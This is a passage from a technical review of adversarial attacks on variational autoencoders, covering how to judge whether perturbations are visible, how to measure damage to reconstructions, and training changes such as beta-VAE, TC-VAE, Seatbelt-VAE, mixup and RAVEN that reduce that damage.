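The first check is whether every pixel in the altered image is within the valid range, from black to white. Displaying the image or saving it to a file will clip any values outside that range, so a person will see a different picture from the one the VAE received.

Rounding can also matter, because most image files store whole grey levels. Tabacof and colleagues mention a strict standard, taken from work on classifiers, that allows only changes smaller than the rounding error. Such a change is invisible, but saving the picture in an ordinary file removes it. An attacker who posts a picture on a web page, as in the kitten example, needs a perturbation that survives saving. The experimenter should therefore round the altered image, then run the VAE on it again and measure the perturbation.

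A similarity score such as MS-SSIM can then screen many images quickly, but it can't replace human judgment. People can judge whether the altered picture looks different from the original when they see both, or whether they would notice anything wrong if they saw only the altered picture, as the sender does in the kitten example. The second standard is much easier for an attacker to meet.

Researchers can test the first standard by showing viewers both pictures in random order and asking which one is altered. If the change is invisible, viewers will be right about half the time. In 100 independent trials, they would get 60 or more right by chance only about 3 percent of the time. The attack studies discussed here rely instead on the researchers' own inspection, or on example pictures that readers can judge.

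People also need to check what the altered image shows, because changing the input into a different digit doesn't count as an attack, however much the reconstruction changes. Kuzina and colleagues tested very large radii in 2022, up to the full pixel range. Attacks designed without considering their defence hid the digit in noise, while attacks designed with it in mind turned a 4 into a 0 or a 9.

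### The random-noise control

Adding random noise of the same size as the perturbation shows whether the damage comes from the attacker's choice of direction or only from the amount of change. Kos and colleagues added such noise to MNIST digits and found that the reconstructions from both their VAE and their VAE-GAN didn't change significantly. We would expect this if only a few directions move the code far.

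However, according to the caption, the noise matched the size of a one-step attack on their classifier, not the optimised attacks behind their main results, so those results have no direct control. In 2020, Camuto and colleagues went further by plotting results for a range of noise levels alongside a range of attack sizes. To compare the two curves, we need to convert the noise to the same norm as the attack. Noise with a variance of 0.01 per pixel has an L2 norm of about 2.8 on an MNIST digit, before clipping.

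Clipping removes about half of the noise on black pixels, the half that would darken them. An attacker may have optimised the perturbation to avoid this loss. The experimenter should therefore scale the noise so that it has the same norm as the perturbation after both are clipped.

Random noise can also serve as a rough guide to whether a perturbation is visible. If noise with a given norm is obvious, a perturbation with the same norm may be too. But smooth shading can be harder to see than speckles with the same norm, so people still have to look at the perturbation itself.

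### Why noise shows on a black background

Most of an MNIST picture is uniformly black, so any change to the background makes it brighter, and there is no texture to hide it. In a photograph, the same change might disappear among hair or leaves. Ordinary MNIST digits have some grey pixels along the edges of their strokes, but Tabacof and colleagues used a version with only pure black and pure white pixels, where any grey looks out of place.

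Structural similarity reflects this effect. For a small window of the picture, the part of the score that compares contrast and structure is usually

(2σxy + c) / (σx² + σy² + c)

Here σx² and σy² are the variances of the pixels in the original and altered windows, σxy is their covariance, and c is a constant, typically 0.0009 for pixels from 0 to 1. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to a perfectly flat window lowers the score from 1 to 0.26, but the same noise lowers it only to 0.99 in a window with a variance of 0.09, which might contain part of a stroke.

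The slower fall that Kuzina and colleagues saw on MNIST seems to contradict this, since digits have far more flat background than faces. This may be because the images are so small that most windows contain part of the stroke, which keeps the average score high. If so, a digit can score well despite visible noise in the background.

### Whether invisible attacks exist

Tabacof and colleagues reported in 2016 that getting very close to the target required heavy distortion of the input. In 2018, Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues reported that no attack reconstructed the target well without immediately visible distortion. But in 2022, Kuzina and colleagues described an original and its attacked copy as "almost indistinguishable", and in 2023, Khan and Storkey said that their attack doesn't affect the input image.

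| Study | Goal | Size of the change | Judgement of the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabacof and colleagues, 2016 | targeted | penalty sweep | heavy distortion for a close match |
| Kos and colleagues, 2017 | targeted | mean L2 of 2.96 on MNIST | original class should remain recognisable |
| Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues, 2018 | targeted | penalty sweep | immediately visible for a good match |
| Kuzina and colleagues, 2022 | untargeted | L-infinity of 0.1 and 0.2 on MNIST | similar by MS-SSIM |
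| Khan and Storkey, 2023 | untargeted | steps of about 0.52 and 0.74 | looks unaffected |

Much of the conflict comes from the attack's goal. The two groups that found visible distortion ran only targeted attacks, which are harder than untargeted ones. Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues suggested that their pictures also give some idea of resistance to untargeted attacks. But they searched for perturbations that move the reconstruction toward a target, so they could easily have missed a smaller one that just ruins it.

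The groups also set different standards for the altered input. Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues wanted a picture that nobody could distinguish from the original. Kos and colleagues required only that a person still recognise the original class, so a visibly grainy digit could pass. Kos and colleagues' success with targeted attacks in 2017 therefore does not contradict the negative finding a year later.

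On MNIST, the papers probably disagree partly because they describe changes of similar size in different words. An L-infinity radius of 0.1 allows an L2 norm of up to 2.8, close to the 2.96 of Kos and colleagues, and a radius of 0.2 allows nearly twice as much. Clipping reduces these limits somewhat. A radius of 0.2 still allows patches of the black background to become 51 grey levels brighter, which would be visible in a side-by-side comparison whatever the similarity score. The pictures from Khan and Storkey are the best evidence here for a nearly invisible attack on digits, though that depends on how the program scaled the steps.

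The negative finding has limits. For their visual comparison, Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues showed 60 attacked images, using five random pairs from each of three datasets for each of four models. Each image came from the middle of its sweep and had roughly average distortion, so it wasn't necessarily the best trade-off for that pair. The models were also small. Kuzina and colleagues reported in 2021 that they could attack the much deeper NVAE with high-quality altered inputs and high-quality reconstructions. Larger pictures may help the attacker, since the same L2 norm spreads over more pixels, but Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues found the faces of CelebA the hardest of their three datasets to attack.

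Recent studies give a radius and aim for invisibility, but they still don't test whether changes of that size are invisible. Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues chose their L-infinity radii by a grid search that balanced damage against imperceptibility, but they measured only the damage to the output, not how visible the change to the input was. For attacks that apply one pattern to all images, they used 0.04 to 0.07 on the beta-VAE, 0.025 to 0.05 on the NVAE and 0.21 to 0.30 on the DiffAE. If pixels run from 0 to 1, the smallest of these is 6 grey levels and the largest is 77, which would be hard to overlook on a face. In their example of a DiffAE attack designed for a single image, they used only 0.08, or 20 grey levels.

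*Enhancing Variational Autoencoders with Smooth Robust Latent Encoding* (2025) considers perturbations that people add to their own pictures to stop image generators from editing them or copying their style. To keep the changes imperceptible, it sets the strength to 16 grey levels out of 255 for the tool PhotoGuard and 8 for MIST. For a third tool, Glaze, it uses the strongest setting in the official program, so readers have no radius to compare with the other two.

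## Measuring the damage to the reconstruction

Attacks on VAEs have no built-in test of success, so researchers need a score for how badly the reconstruction has changed. They use several, and different scores can rank different models as more robust. In this section, x is the original image, x̂ is its reconstruction, x̂c is the reconstruction of the attacked image, t is a target image and t̂ is the target's reconstruction.

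### Pixel error

The mean squared error (MSE) is the squared difference between two images, averaged over all pixels. Khan and Storkey calculate it between x̂c and the original image x. Camuto and colleagues compare x̂c with the clean reconstruction x̂ instead, using the L2 distance. These are different quantities, as this equation shows:

‖x̂c − x‖² = ‖x̂c − x̂‖² + ‖x̂ − x‖² + 2(x̂c − x̂)·(x̂ − x)

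The error against the original includes the clean error, ‖x̂ − x‖², which the VAE makes without any attack. An attack can reduce the error against the original if its change to the reconstruction offsets some of the clean error. For example, if a pixel is 1 in the original and 0.8 in the clean reconstruction, an attack that raises the reconstructed value to 1 removes that pixel's error.

The clean error varies a lot between models. In 2022, Kuzina and colleagues reported a clean MSE on MNIST of 579 at beta = 1 and 2,499 at beta = 10. If pixels run from 0 to 255, these are typical errors of 24 and 50 grey levels. Khan and Storkey plotted error against step size for different betas. Their curves therefore probably start at different heights, and only the rise above each starting point measures the attack's effect.

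The error against x measures how good a picture the receiver gets, whatever the cause of the error. The distance from x̂ is a better measure of the attack's effect. A detector that classifies pictures by how well an autoencoder rebuilds them has only the attacked input, so the relevant distance is between that input and x̂c. *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* describes an attack that maximises this distance directly.

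Researchers should also measure how much the encoder's noise alone changes a reconstruction, since damage of the same size could come from that noise instead of the attack. Camuto and colleagues decode the mean code to get a fixed clean reconstruction.

Percentage increases in damage also depend on how the damage is scored. Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues measure it as an L2 distance, and the largest increase they report for an undefended model is 57 percent. If every distance grew by that much, the mean squared error, which uses squared distances, would grow by about 145 percent.

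The main weakness of pixel error is that it doesn't measure whether the picture still shows the same thing. Suppose a digit in a reconstructed 28-by-28 image has a vertical stroke 2 pixels wide and 20 pixels tall. Moving the stroke sideways by one pixel switches 40 pixels between black and white, which gives an MSE of 0.051 when pixel values range from 0 to 1. Closing the gaps in a 3 to make an 8 might take 20 white pixels, for an MSE of 0.026, so changing the digit would produce about half the error of the harmless shift.

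### Structural and perceptual similarity

Structural similarity (SSIM) compares small windows of two pictures. *Adaptive sampling using variational autoencoder and reinforcement learning* (2025) gives the usual formula. It multiplies the contrast-and-structure fraction from the previous section by a similar fraction for brightness:

(2mₓmᵧ + C₁)/(mₓ² + mᵧ² + C₁)

Here mₓ and mᵧ are the mean pixel values of the two windows, and the constant C₁ prevents division by numbers close to zero.

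The constants in that paper, 6.5025 for brightness and 58.5225 for contrast and structure, are for pixels from 0 to 255. For pixels from 0 to 1, they become 0.0001 and 0.0009. If a program uses the larger constants on pixels from 0 to 1, almost any two images get a high similarity score. For example, a black window and a white window score 0.87 instead of 0.0001.

MS-SSIM repeats the comparison at several sizes, halving both pictures each time, and combines the results. A small shift of a stroke matters less in the shrunken copies, so MS-SSIM is usually less sensitive to it than pixel error is. The standard version uses five sizes and a window of 11 by 11 pixels. An MNIST digit would be less than 2 pixels wide at the smallest size, so MNIST experiments have to use fewer sizes, smaller windows or enlarged pictures. Scores from two papers are comparable only if both papers used the same adjustment.

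In 2021, Kuzina and colleagues introduced three MS-SSIM comparisons for attacks on VAEs. Similarity between the original and attacked inputs should be high, because the attacker wants the change to go unnoticed. Similarity between their reconstructions, x̂ and x̂c, should be low. In a targeted attack, x̂c should also have high similarity to t̂, the reconstruction of the target.

The similarity between x̂ and x̂c is a good general measure for untargeted attacks, but a single value is hard to interpret. For example, the ordinary VAE scored 0.36 on MNIST at a radius of 0.2. If the reconstructions of two random digits also score about 0.36, the attack destroyed all resemblance to the original, but if they score 0.1, much of it survived. A paper should therefore also report the score for unrelated pairs.

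Blur can also inflate the score. A high beta makes reconstructions smoother and more alike, so part of an improvement in MS-SSIM may come from lost detail.

Studies of larger VAEs often add LPIPS, which passes both pictures through a network trained to recognise images and compares the network's internal activations. *Enhancing Variational Autoencoders with Smooth Robust Latent Encoding* uses it alongside SSIM and PSNR (a logarithmic form of MSE) to measure clean reconstruction on 55,000 photographs. For photographs, LPIPS is closer to human judgement than pixel error is, but it relies on a neural network that a perturbation can mislead. If an attack uses LPIPS as its objective, as the attack on AI-image detectors does, part of the gain may come from fooling the scoring network. A second score that the attacker did not optimise would help rule this out.

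The same study of larger VAEs also reports the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the overall statistics of two sets of images rather than each picture with its own reconstruction. FID is therefore a poor measure of attack damage. If a targeted attack swapped the reconstructions in a test set so that each picture got another picture's reconstruction, every reconstruction would be wrong but the FID would not change.

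Scores tend to differ most on low-quality reconstructions. *SoK* (2025) compares attacks that recover training images from a model, which is a different task but uses the same scores. The correlation between SSIM and the pixel-based scores was 0.429 overall, but rose to 0.993 when low-quality reconstructions were excluded. A successful untargeted attack on a VAE produces low-quality reconstructions, so the choice of score probably matters a lot when measuring the damage.

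### Reaching a target or another class

The natural score for a targeted attack is how close x̂c comes to the target. Comparing x̂c with t̂ is fairer to the attacker than comparing it with t. The similarity should also be measured before the attack, because two pullovers, for example, may already have very similar reconstructions, in which case a high similarity to the target afterward means little.

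The attacked input must not resemble the target. *Bitstream Collisions in Neural Image Compression via Adversarial Perturbations* (2025) checks this for attacks that alter a picture so that a neural compressor gives it the same compressed file as a target picture. For one compressor, the altered pictures had an average MS-SSIM of 0.75 with their originals and 0.14 with the targets. Two standard attacks left their inputs about as similar to the originals (0.74 and 0.69) but never succeeded. Papers therefore have to report input similarity together with a measure of success.

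With labelled images, a classifier can decide whether the reconstruction has changed class. Kos and colleagues trained one on the latent codes. Since a code can fool this classifier without changing the picture, they didn't classify the attacked image's code directly. Instead, they decoded it, passed the reconstruction through the encoder again and classified the new code. On attacked images, this second pass improved the classifier's accuracy by 60 percent on average. They then calculated two rates, leaving out originals that already belonged to the target class:

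- the share of reconstructions whose predicted class differs from the original's true class
- the share whose predicted class is the target class

The rate at which reconstructions change to any other class suits untargeted attacks, while the rate at which they change to the target class suits an attacker who wants a particular digit. The two rates can differ widely. Classifier attacks on 8s that aimed for a 4 never produced one, but all of the reconstructions changed class.

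Neither rate is fully reliable. In the same experiment, only 3 percent of the 5s counted as changed, although the group says the reconstructions looked like a 0 or a 3. The classifier evidently missed changes that people could see. In another experiment, attacks aimed at a single picture of an 8 changed the class of every 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 and 9, but none of the results were classified as an 8. Perhaps the classifier wouldn't label t̂, the VAE's own reconstruction of that 8, as an 8 either, in which case even a perfect attack would score zero. Running the classifier on t̂ first would show whether this is the reason.

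Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues object that a class rate measures the meaning of the reconstruction but not its appearance. By this measure, an attack fails if it turns a handwritten 3 into a differently written 3, or smears the 3 but leaves it recognisable. The measure also requires images that are divided into classes, so Kos and colleagues judged their attacks on faces by eye.

The share of images that keep their class can also get close to zero before the picture is fully damaged. In 2022, Kuzina and colleagues attacked a classifier that used the latent codes of an ordinary MNIST VAE. The share fell only from 8 percent at a radius of 0.1 to 5 percent at 0.2, while MS-SSIM, measured in separate attacks on the encoder, nearly halved. On Fashion-MNIST, the share was at most 2 percent for every undefended model, which makes it useless for ranking them. At a radius of zero, the share was already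 down to 90 percent on MNIST and 78 percent on Fashion-MNIST, so some of the loss was not caused by the attack.

### The distortion–distortion plot

A score at one perturbation size can't show how much an attacker gains by distorting the input a little more. The plots that Tabacof and colleagues made from their penalty sweep do show this, and in 2018 Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues named them distortion–distortion plots. In symbols, the coordinates of each point are

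- horizontal: ‖η‖ / ‖t − x‖
- vertical: (‖x̂c − t‖ − ‖t̂ − t‖) / (‖x̂ − t‖ − ‖t̂ − t‖)

The vertical coordinate falls from 1 towards 0 as the attack succeeds, so curves for a vulnerable model drop steeply at the left.

To get their area score, Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues joined the points with straight lines and measured the area under the resulting curve. A larger area means a more resistant model. For example, if the curve passes through the points (0, 1), (0.5, 0.2) and (1, 0), its left half has an average height of 0.6 and a width of 0.5, so its area is 0.3. The right half has an average height of 0.1 and the same width, so its area is 0.05. The total is 0.35.

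If the VAE reconstructs the blends faithfully, the curve for the blending baseline from the previous section is a straight line from (0, 1) to (1, 0), and the area under it is 0.5. An attack with a larger area does worse than blending would on such a model. A curve that stays high even at a horizontal value of 1 suggests that the attack's search failed, not that the model is robust.

The area gives equal weight to small and large perturbations, although an attacker who wants to stay hidden cares only about the small ones. A curve through (0, 1), (0.1, 0.6) and (1, 0) has the same area as the curve in the previous example, 0.35, but a distortion of 0.1 takes the attacker 40 percent of the way to the target instead of 16 percent. Measuring the area only up to a stated distortion would distinguish the two models.

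Another problem is that the vertical axis uses L2 distance, so a blurred mixture of the original and the target can score well without looking like either. Using L2 distance also favours attacks on the output, which minimise the same distance. The group also tried the slope of a line fitted to the points, but found that the area matched their impression of the pictures better.

### How a second attack changes the ranking

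Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues used the area score to compare a fully connected VAE, a convolutional VAE and the step-by-step model DRAW. They tested DRAW with 1 step and with 16, and with and without its attention mechanism, which lets it work on one part of the picture at a time. They tested the resulting six model variants on three datasets, with two code sizes and two attacks (on the latent code and on the output), for a total of 72 conditions. Each condition used the 20 image pairs and 51 penalty values mentioned earlier.

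These are the average areas, multiplied by 100, for four of the variants:

| Model | MNIST, latent attack | MNIST, output attack | SVHN, latent attack | SVHN, output attack | CelebA, latent attack | CelebA, output attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected VAE | 27 | 35 | 19 | 19 | 31 | 27 |
| Convolutional VAE | 35 | 56 | 18 | 19 | 28 | 24 |
| DRAW, 16 steps, no attention | 71 | 29 | 74 | 21 | 81 | 29 |
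| DRAW, 16 steps, attention | 91 | 69 | 96 | 34 | 97 | 40 |

DRAW with attention seems almost impossible to attack when tested with the latent attack, but its scores fall to 69, 34 and 40 under the output attack. The 16-step DRAW without attention scores far above the fully connected VAE under the latent attack, but about the same under the output attack. Someone who tried only the latent attack would have badly overestimated the resistance of both DRAW models.

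The scores above 90 should have raised suspicion anyway, because they are far worse for the attacker than the 50 expected from blending. The MNIST score of 69 is also above 50, so a better attack might lower it further.

The group concluded that both the repeated steps and the attention mechanism make DRAW more resistant, but this is less clear for the steps. Without attention, going from 1 step to 16 raised the score by 44 to 65 points under the latent attack. The gain is only 2 to 12 points if we take the lower of the two attack scores each time. By this stricter standard, DRAW with attention still scores higher than both ordinary VAEs on every dataset.

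The group's overall figures average the scores from the two attacks, which gives the 16-step DRAW without attention a 50 on MNIST. An attacker would use the more effective attack, so the score of 29 under that attack is closer to the model's true resistance. Choosing the better attack separately for each image pair could lower the score further.

### Scores from inside the model

The attacker's final loss is the value of the objective when the search stops. When the attack targets the latent code, this loss is computed without the reconstruction. It takes no extra work to obtain, and it is useful for comparing restarts on the same image and for checking that a search has converged. Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues, for example, plotted the progress of their attacks and found that the standard ones levelled off early on the worst-conditioned models.

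The final loss is a poor basis for comparing models or objectives, because their losses can have different units. If the objective includes a penalty, the loss also combines the attack's success with the size of the perturbation. A final loss of 5 could mean a remaining distance of 4 and a penalty of 1, or the reverse. Even among restarts of the same attack, the one with the best latent loss may not distort the reconstruction the most.

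The other score is the symmetric KL divergence between the codes of the original and the attacked image. Kuzina and colleagues proposed it in 2021 as a measure of robustness, where a high value means the attack changed the code a lot. It can help show how an attack works, but it doesn't apply to models with deterministic codes, and it depends heavily on the encoder's noise. For a shift d at a fixed standard deviation σ, the score is d²/(2σ²), so the same shift of 0.5 gives 12.5 when σ = 0.1 but only 0.5 when σ = 0.5.

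A more basic problem is that a perfect targeted attack gives the altered image exactly the target's code, so the score equals the divergence between the codes of the original and the target. That divergence depends on how the model arranges its codes, not on how well it resists the attack. Suppose the means of the two codes are 1 apart in one model, with σ = 0.1, and 0.8 apart in another, with σ = 0.5. The divergences are 50 and 1.28, so the second model looks 39 times as robust, although both attacks succeeded completely. Dividing the score by the divergence between the original and the target would correct for this.

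The 2021 experiments on Fashion-MNIST show that a latent score can be misleading, because a higher beta improved the score but left the attacked reconstructions closer to the targets than to the originals. Kuzina and colleagues used codes of 128 numbers and limited the perturbation to a norm of 1, which in L2 terms is about 9 grey levels per pixel. They selected 50 test images, with equal numbers from each class. The targeted attacks used 10 targets per image, which gave 500 attacked images. The untargeted attacks used six starts per image, which gave 300.

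The attacked inputs stayed about as similar to the originals as beta rose, so the attacker didn't have to distort the input more. The untargeted attacks still worked at high values of beta.

Comparing similarity to the target with similarity to the original is more convincing here than using either alone. If a high beta blurs all the reconstructions and makes them more alike, both similarities should rise. The 500 attacks share 50 originals and 10 targets, so the evidence is narrower than the number of attacks might suggest.

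The group's 2022 results fit the same pattern. On Fashion-MNIST, their beta-VAE had an MS-SSIM of 0.52 at a radius of 0.1, against 0.59 for the ordinary VAE. Each value has a standard error of 0.03, so the difference doesn't show that the beta-VAE was worse, but the results show no sign of the improvement that a latent score might suggest.

The spectral scores of Khan and Storkey have a similar limitation, because they measure the encoder's sensitivity rather than the damage to the picture.

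### What to report

Averages can hide very different outcomes. A mean MS-SSIM of 0.9 could mean that every picture lost a little detail, or that 80 percent came back unchanged and the rest scored 0.5. Camuto and colleagues avoid this problem by plotting the whole distribution of damage over their 25 attacked images. A useful report of an attack on a VAE includes:

- the attack radius, the norm and the pixel scale
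- the similarity between each attacked input and its original, and also its target if it has one
- the clean reconstruction error of every model
- at least one score that compares reconstructions, with reference values for unaltered images and unrelated pairs
- the worst result for each image over several attacks and restarts
- the number of images and the spread of results over them, such as the median and the worst tenth

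## Changes to training and decoding that reduce the damage

The explanations for latent distortion suggest different remedies. If empty regions of the latent space cause the damage, matching the codes more closely to the prior should help. If the encoder adds too little noise, adding more should help. If the encoder gives altered images the wrong codes, training it on altered images or correcting its codes before decoding should help most. Most remedies change several of these things at once, and nearly all reduce reconstruction quality, lower classification accuracy or increase computing time.

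### Raising beta

Raising beta changes only one number in the training objective. Khan and Storkey trained 50 VAEs on MNIST and 50 on Fashion-MNIST, with beta spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.01 to 10. For every test image, they computed the largest eigenvalue of the pullback metric (its spectral radius). This eigenvalue fell as beta rose on both datasets, so the encoder became less sensitive in its most sensitive direction.

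On that scale, 33 of the 50 beta values are below 1. Much of the trend may therefore exist only because VAEs with a very weak KL term are especially fragile, and that isn't evidence that raising beta above 1 helps.

The spectral radius also captures only part of beta's effect. Suppose a code coordinate has a total variance of 1 over the dataset, and a higher beta raises its noise σ from 0.1 to 0.7. The variance of its means then falls from 0.99 to 0.51. If the encoder otherwise responds to images as before, the spectral radius roughly halves. But the same pixel change now moves the mean only a tenth as far in units of σ, and the larger σ also forces the decoder to be less steep. Most of the protection in this example comes from the noise, so we can't tell from a falling spectral radius whether noise or a better match to the prior is responsible.

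The cost is blur. Khan and Storkey describe the reconstructions at high beta as over-smooth. Kuzina and colleagues measured the loss in 2022, along with that of the TC-VAE, the model with a penalty on dependence between code coordinates. These are the mean squared errors on unaltered test images:

| Beta | beta-VAE, MNIST | TC-VAE, MNIST | beta-VAE, Fashion-MNIST | TC-VAE, Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
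| 1 | 579 | 579 | 814 | 814 |
| 2 | 824 | 828 | 1,021 | 980 |
| 5 | 1,485 | 1,325 | 1,458 | 1,025 |
| 10 | 2,499 | 1,686 | 1,842 | 1,570 |

At beta = 1, both models are the ordinary VAE. At beta = 2, they lose about the same amount of detail, but at higher values the TC-VAE loses less.

### Penalising total correlation

The TC-VAE loses less detail because it penalises only part of the KL term. Averaged over the dataset, the KL term is the sum of three quantities: the information that the codes carry about the images, the dependence between code coordinates, and the mismatch between each separate coordinate and the prior. The beta-VAE multiplies all three by beta, including the information needed for reconstruction. The TC-VAE gives extra weight only to the dependence, which is called the total correlation:

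KL( q(z) ‖ q(z₁) q(z₂) … )

Here q(z) is the aggregate posterior, and each q(zⱼ) is the distribution of one of its coordinates. The total correlation is zero when the coordinates are independent.

It isn't obvious why independent coordinates should resist attacks. Willetts and colleagues argue that the total correlation penalty makes the approximate posteriors of different images overlap more, and they found that on CelebA it raised the encoder's noise further than a beta-VAE did. For example, suppose two code coordinates each have a variance of 1, including noise, and their means have a correlation of 0.9. If the noise variance is 0.01, the total correlation is 0.79. If it is 0.5, the total correlation falls to 0.11, because half of each coordinate's variance is then independent noise. The encoder can therefore reduce the penalty by adding noise, so this remedy tests the low-noise explanation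 at least as much as the one about empty regions.

Willetts and colleagues ran targeted latent attacks on three sets of computer-generated images: simple shapes (dSprites), chairs and 3D faces. On all three, the attacker's final loss was much higher with a beta above 1 than with the ordinary VAE, though in many cases it fell again when beta became too large. The penalty was designed to encourage disentanglement, which means separating a picture's features into different coordinates. The group doesn't credit disentanglement for the improvement, because the more robust models weren't noticeably more disentangled.

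An attack on a celebrity photograph shows the limits of the penalty. The attack altered a picture of Hugh Jackman to make its reconstruction look like a picture of Anna Wintour. The ordinary VAE returned a face much like Wintour's. The TC-VAE's output resembled neither Wintour nor Jackman, so the targeted attack failed, although the same result would have counted as a success for an untargeted attack.

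### The Seatbelt-VAE

To recover the lost detail, Willetts and colleagues applied the penalty to a VAE with several layers of codes. They first chained the layers so that the decoder received only the lowest one, but the penalty didn't improve robustness. They suspect that an attacker could ignore the other layers and change only the one the decoder used.

The Seatbelt-VAE gives the decoder every layer of latent variables and penalises the total correlation of the top layer. The attack designed for it tries to bring all the layers close to the target's codes at once, which worked better than attacking only the top or bottom layer. The researchers tested three types of attack: a latent attack with KL divergence, a latent attack with Wasserstein distance, and an attack on the output. They ran 500 attacks of each type on each trained model, using 10 image pairs and 50 penalty constants. The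 Seatbelt-VAE resisted all three types better than the single-layer TC-VAE, and its reconstruction of the attacked photograph of Jackman still looked like him.

At the highest values of beta, the attacker's final KL loss on the chairs and faces was about 10 million times its value at beta = 1. The actual improvement was much smaller. With fixed noise, the KL divergence grows with the square of the distance between codes in units of σ, so a ten-million-fold increase means the distance grew only about 3,200-fold. The loss also sums over all the layers, so one layer with very little noise can dominate it. The negative log-probability of the target picture, which measures how poorly the output matches the target, only doubled. This is still a real gain, and the group reports that blur doesn't explain it.

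The attacked input for the Seatbelt-VAE barely differed from the original. Willetts and colleagues take this as a sign of robustness, because the search found no way to improve the attack. But a search that stalled because its gradients vanished would also stay near its starting point. Standard attacks missed the most damage on another VAE with many layers of codes, among the models that Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues tested. The Seatbelt-VAE therefore needs testing with attacks designed to avoid stalling.

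The group also trained classifiers on the latent codes of SVHN house numbers and CIFAR10 photographs, then attacked the VAE with targets from another class. This test depends less on the scale of the codes:

| Dataset | Model | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | VAE | 0.72 | 0.15 |
| SVHN | TC-VAE | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| SVHN | Seatbelt-VAE | 0.78 | 0.57 |
| CIFAR10 | VAE | 0.57 | 0.16 |
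| CIFAR10 | TC-VAE | 0.49 | 0.26 |
| CIFAR10 | Seatbelt-VAE | 0.48 | 0.39 |

On CIFAR10, both robust models lost 8 or 9 points of accuracy on unaltered pictures. All the attacks used the same penalty constant, so the size of the perturbation may differ between models.

### Filling the gaps with blended images

Khan and Storkey wanted the robustness of a high beta without its blur. Their remedy borrows mixup, a training method for classifiers. It takes two training images and their codes, and blends both pairs in the same proportion α:

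x_m = αx₁ + (1 − α)x₂ and z_m = αz₁ + (1 − α)z₂

Training then adds this penalty, where f is the encoder and g is the decoder:

‖z_m − f(x_m)‖ + ‖g(z_m) − x_m‖

The first part trains the encoder to map the blended image to the blended code. The second part trains the decoder to map the blended code back to the blended image, which gives it a defined target in regions of the code space that training would otherwise leave empty.

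The encoder part also makes the code change more evenly as the input changes. Suppose two digits are 10 apart in pixel distance and their codes are 8 apart. An encoder that meets the condition exactly moves the code by 0.8 per unit of pixel change along the whole path between them. Without the condition, the encoder could fit the whole change into a tenth of that distance, at 8 per unit, and an attacker could exploit the region where the code changes that quickly.

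The penalty lowered the spectral radius on both datasets. But shrinking all the codes also reduces the first part of the penalty and lowers the spectral radius, without making the reconstructions more robust. Khan and Storkey show example reconstructions but do not compare their reconstruction error with that of an equally robust beta-VAE, so the claim that mixup avoids the trade-off rests mainly on visual inspection.

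They acknowledge that mixup can leave gaps, depending on the weight of the penalty and the size of the dataset. They also drew α from a Beta distribution with both parameters at 0.5, which favours blends close to one of the originals, so about 41 percent of blends are at least 90 percent one image. Blending also covers only some of the changes an attacker can make. If a corner pixel is black in every training image, it is black in every blend too, so the penalty never tests how the encoder responds when an attacker lightens it.

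### Training the encoder on altered images

In *Adversarially Robust Representations with Smooth Encoders*, Cemgil, Ghaisas and colleagues (2020) trace the problem to the training objective, which doesn't control the encoder on inputs unlike the training data. To add that control, they train a smooth encoder. For each training image, they search for a perturbation that moves its approximate posterior as far as possible, then penalize the distance between the posteriors of the original and altered images, using a form of the Wasserstein distance. Training needs no labels but requires an attack on every batch of images.

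Adding random noise to training images takes much less computation than these searches. *Robust VAEs via Generating Process of Noise Augmented Data* (Irobe, Aoki and colleagues, 2024) compared a VAE trained on MNIST alone with one trained on MNIST plus copies with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.05 per pixel. The noisy copies did not significantly improve a classifier's accuracy on the codes of attacked images. They also increased the average squared distance between the codes of a test image and its noisy copy from 0.89 to 3.24, although they were intended to reduce it.

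This result makes sense because training a VAE to rebuild each noisy copy, noise included, doesn't reward it for giving the copy the same code as the clean image. Separate codes may even help it reproduce some of the noise. Training on altered images is therefore not enough unless the objective also rewards similar codes for similar images.

Irobe and colleagues added this reward through the prior. Their model, RAVEN, assumes that the codes of the original and the noisy copy both come from one shared code, each with a small random deviation of standard deviation s. If μ and μ′ are the means of the two codes in one coordinate, the new KL term includes the penalty

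(μ − μ′)² / 4s²

For MNIST, RAVEN uses s = 0.01, so a difference of 0.1 between the means adds a penalty of 25. The average squared distance between paired codes fell to 0.53, and the classifier resisted strong attacks better than it did with the ordinary VAE, the noise-trained VAE or a smooth encoder. RAVEN also had a lower reconstruction error than the ordinary VAE on unaltered images, with 796 against 862 on MNIST and 821 against 916 on Fashion-MNIST.

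The printed settings are inconsistent with the measured distance. A squared distance of 0.53 would incur a penalty of about 1,300, far more than the entire reconstruction loss of a typical MNIST VAE. The program may have weighted the terms differently or used another value of s for that comparison. The same KL term also favours very little encoder noise, with σ around 0.014 for s = 0.01. If RAVEN's encoder had so little noise, its robustness would be evidence against the view that low noise makes encoders fragile. But the group measured classification accuracy under attack, not the attacked reconstructions, so small changes in the latent code could still cause large changes in the decoder's output.

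In 2025, *Enhancing Variational Autoencoders with Smooth Robust Latent Encoding* applied training on attacked images to the autoencoder of the image generator Stable Diffusion.

### Matching the whole distribution or each pair of codes

An ablation by Saseendran, Skubch and colleagues (2022), in *Trading off Image Quality for Robustness is not Necessary*, comes closest to separating the effect of empty regions from that of encoder errors. They used a deterministic autoencoder. Training added Gaussian noise to its codes before decoding and pushed the codes to fill a chosen mixture of Gaussians. The group compared three versions on MNIST, using untargeted attacks on the output with an L2 radius of 3 and measuring similarity with MS-SSIM:

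- matching the codes of ordinary images to the mixture gave a similarity of 0.37, against 0.27 for an ordinary VAE
- matching the codes of attacked training images to the same mixture as well raised it to 0.56
- also tying each attacked image's code to the code of its original raised it to 0.82

The second version controls the overall distribution of codes, but an attacked image can still land in the wrong part of the mixture. The third version prevents this by coupling the pairs, and it improved results the most. So a well-filled latent space seems to help somewhat, but training the encoder to match images that belong together helps more. This is the result we would expect from the argument about the shuffled latent space, since shuffling leaves the overall distribution unchanged.

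The group then compared its coupled version with other remedies. These are the similarities under the same kind of attack at L2 radii of 1, 3 and 5:

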